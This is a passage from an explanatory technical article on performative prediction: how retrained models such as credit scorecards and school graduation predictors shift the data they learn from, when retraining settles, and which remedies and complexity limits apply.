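The applicants' records are real, but their reaction is simulated, so the case doesn't show how real applicants would react. Simulating the reaction is usual in the field. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has built a distribution map by deploying a series of models and recording the data that each produced. Such a record would cover only the models tried, and collecting it could be expensive or unethical. The simulated applicants also react at once, whereas real ones may take years.

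### Where the experiment departs from the theorem

Redrawing only the strategic features leaves the constants unchanged if two further assumptions hold. The first, which Mofakhami and colleagues state, is that strategic and non-strategic features are independent. This is doubtful for credit data, where the number of loans a person has probably depends on income. If the features are dependent, redrawing can create combinations that were rare or absent in the base distribution, such as a very low income with many large loans. Those combinations could become far more common than the constant c = 1/(2 − δ) allows, and the records would also lose some of the realism that resampling was meant to preserve.

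The proof's second assumption is that the chance of default for a given set of features is the same under every model. But in the experiment, an applicant who takes over someone else's credit lines keeps their original label. With independent features, this fits the assumption only if the strategic features add no information about default beyond what the other features provide. It isn't enough that the strategic features don't cause default, because they could still help predict it.

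As an extreme example, suppose that 10% of applicants have many credit lines, that all of them default and nobody else does, and that everyone's other features are identical. Let δ be 0.7, and suppose a model gives this 10% the top score, so the bank rejects them all. Each takes the credit lines of a random applicant but keeps the default label, so defaulters with many credit lines fall from 10% of the data to 1%. If a second model scores them slightly lower, a few keep their original records, which is a large relative change in such a small group. Comparing the two models shows that ε must be at least 9, whereas the formula 1/δ gives 1.4. The network factor is then above 2 instead of 0.86, so the guarantee no longer holds.

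No real feature separates defaulters this cleanly, and retraining might converge anyway. But unless the strategic features are uninformative in the sense above, the theorem does not guarantee that the experiment converges at δ = 0.7.

Mofakhami and colleagues write that the stable model relies less on "non-strategic" features, but their next sentences make clear that they mean strategic ones. During retraining, the network is trained on the same non-strategic features and labels, paired with randomly changing strategic features, so it learns to give the strategic features less weight. This can happen only if the strategic features initially helped to predict default and the random changes weakened that connection.

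## When the conditions fail: other ways to stop a feedback loop

A loop can fail to settle even when every round of training finds the model with the lowest loss. Mofakhami and colleagues constructed one to show that their theorem would be false if it used the Wasserstein distance instead of the chi-squared divergence. The model multiplies a single feature x by s/ε, where s = tanh(θ) + 2 is a number between 1 and 3. After deployment, every record has x = εs. The loss is lowest when the prediction is 3.75, whatever the outcome. A new model with value s′ predicts s′s on these records, so retraining chooses s′ = 3.75/s.

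Retraining from s = 1.5 gives 2.5, then 1.5 again, and so on forever. A stable model exists at s = √3.75, about 1.94, but the loop never reaches it. Other starting points don't help, because dividing 3.75 by s and then dividing 3.75 by the result gives s again.

Each new model predicts exactly 3.75 on the records from the previous deployment, so the training loss is always as low as it can be. Once deployed, the same model predicts either 6.25 or 2.25. The training loss alone doesn't show this, but a developer can detect it by measuring each model's loss again after the population has reacted, or by comparing each model with the one from two rounds earlier.

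The feature moves by only ε between the two models, and ε can be arbitrarily small. But the slope s/ε gets steeper as ε shrinks, so the effect on the prediction stays the same size. The chi-squared divergence is infinite here because the two models' records do not overlap.

### Decisions made by a cutoff

Real loops can break the conditions in a more ordinary way. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of public schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. If the help works, graduation rates jump at the cutoff. As evidence of such a jump, they cite a study of Wisconsin public schools that Perdomo co-wrote. As with the loan threshold in the previous section, no finite sensitivity holds for every pair of models. Mofakhami and colleagues left such reactions to decisions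 for future work.

When decisions depend on a cutoff, there may be no stable model. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a school has only one kind of student, and a model predicts their chance θ of graduating. If θ is ½ or less, the school helps and everyone graduates. If θ is higher, the school does nothing and nobody graduates. When the model predicts 0, everyone graduates, so retraining raises the prediction to 1. Then nobody graduates, so retraining lowers it to 0 again, and the cycle repeats forever. The 1954 argument that some forecast must come true does not apply here, because the outcome jumps at θ = ½ instead of changing continuously with the forecast.

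The effect of the help doesn't have to be this extreme. If it raises the graduation rate from 50% to 90% and the cutoff is 70%, retraining alternates between predictions of 0.5 and 0.9.

### Training on older data as well

One remedy is to keep the old data. Khorsandi and colleagues train each new model on a weighted mix of the datasets from several deployments. The simplest version gives equal weight to the last two datasets. In the alternating example above, this produces the values 1.5, 2.5, 1.76, 1.71, 2.16, 1.91, 1.83 and 2.00, and later values approach 1.94. These values come from a separate calculation, because their theorem does not cover this example, where the divergence is infinite.

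For convex classes of functions, the theorem shows that if C is close to 1, averaging the last two datasets converges whenever √ε M/γ is below 2/√3 (about 1.155), instead of the usual limit of 1.

However, the higher threshold does not hold in general. Averaging works in the example because the models alternate, so the average of the last two datasets changes little from round to round. If the models keep moving in the same direction, the average moves as far each round as the latest dataset does, and averaging only delays the movement.

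A counterexample to the theorem needs two equally large groups of people. The model predicts one number for each group, and the two predictions are the coordinates of a point in the plane. Each person's outcome is 1 or −1. Suppose that after deployment, the groups' average outcomes are the coordinates of the same point rotated by 10 degrees and moved 1.1 times as far from the origin. If the loss is squared error and the point must stay within 0.01 of the origin, √ε M/γ is about 1.11, so by the theorem, averaging should converge. But once the point is on the edge of the allowed disc, ordinary retraining moves it 10 degrees around the edge each round, and averaging can keep moving it 6⅔ degrees each round forever.

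Averaging helped in Khorsandi and colleagues' credit-scoring test with resample-if-rejected applicants. They measured how much each model's loss changed when the population reacted to it. Using two datasets instead of one nearly halved this change in the early rounds, and some of the advantage remained after 50 rounds. Adding more datasets helped further, but by less and less. Using the latest half of all datasets worked about as well as using all of them. Training time and memory grow in proportion to the number of datasets, so a lender would probably gain most from the first few datasets it adds.

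Khorsandi and colleagues show that training on a mix, however it is weighted, leaves the set of stable models unchanged, so it cannot make retraining settle in the school example, which has no stable model. They also prove that in the 2020 setting, no weighting can guarantee a contraction factor below half of εβ/γ. Their proof uses a problem with many dimensions in which each deployment reveals only one more dimension, so older datasets contain no information about those not yet revealed.

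### Accepting a near-stationary model

Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, drop convexity altogether and ask for less in return. They look for a model at which the average gradient is close to zero on the data that the model itself produces:

‖E[∇ℓ(z; θ)]‖² ≤ δ, with z drawn from D(θ).

At such a point, further gradient steps barely change the model, but a full refit still might. For example, the two-weight network from the first section has a gradient of zero at a = b = 0, although other weights fit its record perfectly.

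Li and Wai analyze a developer who takes one gradient step on fresh data, deploys the result, and repeats. Part of the error δ shrinks as the number of steps grows, and the rest remains. When the model shifts the data only weakly, the remaining error is roughly proportional to the sensitivity ε if the gradients come from samples, and to ε² if they are exact. Taking many steps between deployments also reduces the remaining error to the order of ε², which suits organizations that cannot release models often. The guarantee applies to a model picked at random from the run, so the last one could be worse.

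The guarantee doesn't require ε to stay below a threshold, but it is weak when the effect is strong. The population must still respond smoothly to changes in the parameters, which rules out most cutoffs. Li and Wai allow two ways to measure the response. One is the Wasserstein distance, combined with a limit on how fast the loss changes from record to record. The other is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, combined with a bounded loss. Total variation is less strict than the chi-squared divergence. If a group's share of applicants rises from 0% to 5%, the total variation distance is 0.05, while the chi-squared divergence is infinite.

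Li and Wai tested the method on a spam filter, a network with 3,421 parameters trained on a dataset of 4,601 emails. Simulated spammers adjusted their messages to lower the filter's score. The gradient shrank and stayed small, and the strength of the spammers' reaction made little difference. In theory, the error can grow with that strength, and Li and Wai suspect that it did not because of how they modeled the spammers. Waiting longer between deployments helped more when the reaction was strong.

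### Randomizing over successive models

Farina and Perdomo's result requires no assumption about how people respond, so it covers cutoffs. They keep every model that the training process deploys and draw one at random for each prediction, instead of looking for one stable model. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

They obtain the mixture from online learning, the study of algorithms that must choose a model before seeing each new record. The regret of such an algorithm after T rounds is

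ℓ(z₁; θ₁) + … + ℓ(z_T; θ_T) − the lowest total loss of any single θ on the same records.

For some algorithms, regret divided by T goes to zero for every possible sequence of records, even one where each record depends on the model just deployed, so it doesn't matter how the population responds. The records are only samples from the distributions the models produce, but the sampling errors average out to zero. The mixture of all T models is then stable up to an error of regret/T, on average over the samples.

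In the school example, suppose each new model is the best fit to all records so far. Starting from 0, the predictions are 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½ and so on. They approach ½, and the school helps in every second round. If the school drew one of these models at random for each student, about half would get help and graduate. No fixed prediction would fit the resulting records noticeably better than ½.

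The same argument works if the data depend on the whole history of deployments. This matters for lending, where applicants may still be reacting to an earlier scorecard when the lender deploys the next one. The guarantee is then that no single model would have had a noticeably lower average loss over the same rounds than the sequence of deployed models.

The number of deployments can be very large. If gradients have length at most 1 and the allowed parameters are at most 1 apart, gradient descent on a convex loss is guaranteed to reach an error of 0.01 after 22,500 deployments. If the loss is strongly convex with curvature 1, the same error is guaranteed after about 340.

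In September 2026, Farina and Perdomo published a method that needs far fewer deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* shows that about d·log(1/α) are enough for a model with d parameters and an error of α, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. After each deployment, the method uses the average gradient on the new data to discard part of the remaining parameter range. It then calculates how often to use each model, without further deployments. Reducing α from 0.01 to 0.0001 roughly doubles the number of deployments, whereas under the earlier guarantee for convex losses it multiplies the number by 10,000.

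Neither method covers ordinary neural-network training. The general regret theorem does not assume convexity, but the algorithms that Farina and Perdomo use to achieve low regret need a loss that is convex in the parameters. They also show that some non-convex losses have no nearly stable mixture. One example is the loss 1 − (z − θ)², with θ between 0 and 1. If the data follow the model exactly, so that z = θ, every model has a loss of 1 on its own data, but for any mixture, either θ = 0 or θ = 1 would do better by at least ¼.

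A developer could perhaps freeze all but the last layer of a network, because squared error is convex in the weights of a linear last layer. But the frozen layers might fit the later data badly. Randomizing also has a drawback for applicants, since two identical people could get different scores on the same day.

### Why a single stable model can be hard to find

A bank might prefer using a single model to choosing one at random. Farina and Perdomo show that, under the assumptions of the 2020 theorem, averaging the parameters in their September mixtures gives a single model that is nearly stable. This holds even if the factor εβ/γ is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can fail.

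When the factor exceeds 1, there is probably no efficient general method for finding a nearly stable model. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is then PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which has no known efficient algorithm. It remains hard with a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters. How far the factor must exceed 1 for the problem to be hard depends on the accuracy required. For an error of 0.001, the theorem gives hard cases with factors of no more than about 1.07. If the factor exceeds 1 by a small enough amount, an efficient algorithm still exists.

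These are worst cases, and a particular loop may be much easier, like the credit simulator in the first section. The result is mainly a reason not to expect a better training algorithm to solve the problem for every population.

A heavier penalty on large parameters can bring the factor back below 1. However, Anagnostides and colleagues caution that this may remove the meaningful equilibria, much as a heavy penalty made the two-weight network useless.

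### What a stable model is worth

Even if one of these methods succeeds, the result may not be a good model. Farina and Perdomo point to earlier work in which the stable model has the highest possible loss after deployment. A small change to the loop computed by hand in the first section produces the same result. If every record takes the value z = 0.75θ, with θ between −1 and 1 and the loss still θ²/2 − zθ, retraining replaces θ with 0.75θ and converges to 0. But each model's loss on the data that results from deploying it is −θ²/4, which is highest at θ = 0, so retraining settles on the worst model available.

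Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in a record, every stable model is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. In the loop just described, this limit is 1.5, but the optimal models at −1 and 1 are only 1 away from the stable one, so the limit rules nothing out. It is more informative when the model's effect on the data is weak. The result does not carry over to neural networks, because γ here measures strong convexity in the parameters. Mofakhami and colleagues do not offer a replacement.

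Stability is useful in practice because it ends the need to retrain. A bank with a stable scorecard can stop replacing it every time its applicants adapt, although it would still have to retrain if the economy changed.

An optimal model is not always better for the people it scores. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between getting a low loss after deployment by learning current patterns and getting it by steering people towards more predictable behavior. The optimal model in the first section's squared-error example steered people.

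The school example shows that either concept may capture little of what matters to the people involved. A single model fixed at ½ is optimal, with a loss of ¼, and everyone graduates because the school helps them all. The random mixture approaches the same loss, but about half the students do not graduate, which a school comparing only prediction errors would miss.

Mofakhami and colleagues ask for care in deploying models that can change people's behavior, especially in elections and social media moderation. They describe their contribution as mainly theoretical, but note that it supports using much more powerful models in such settings, and warn of "the potential for undue influence on society".
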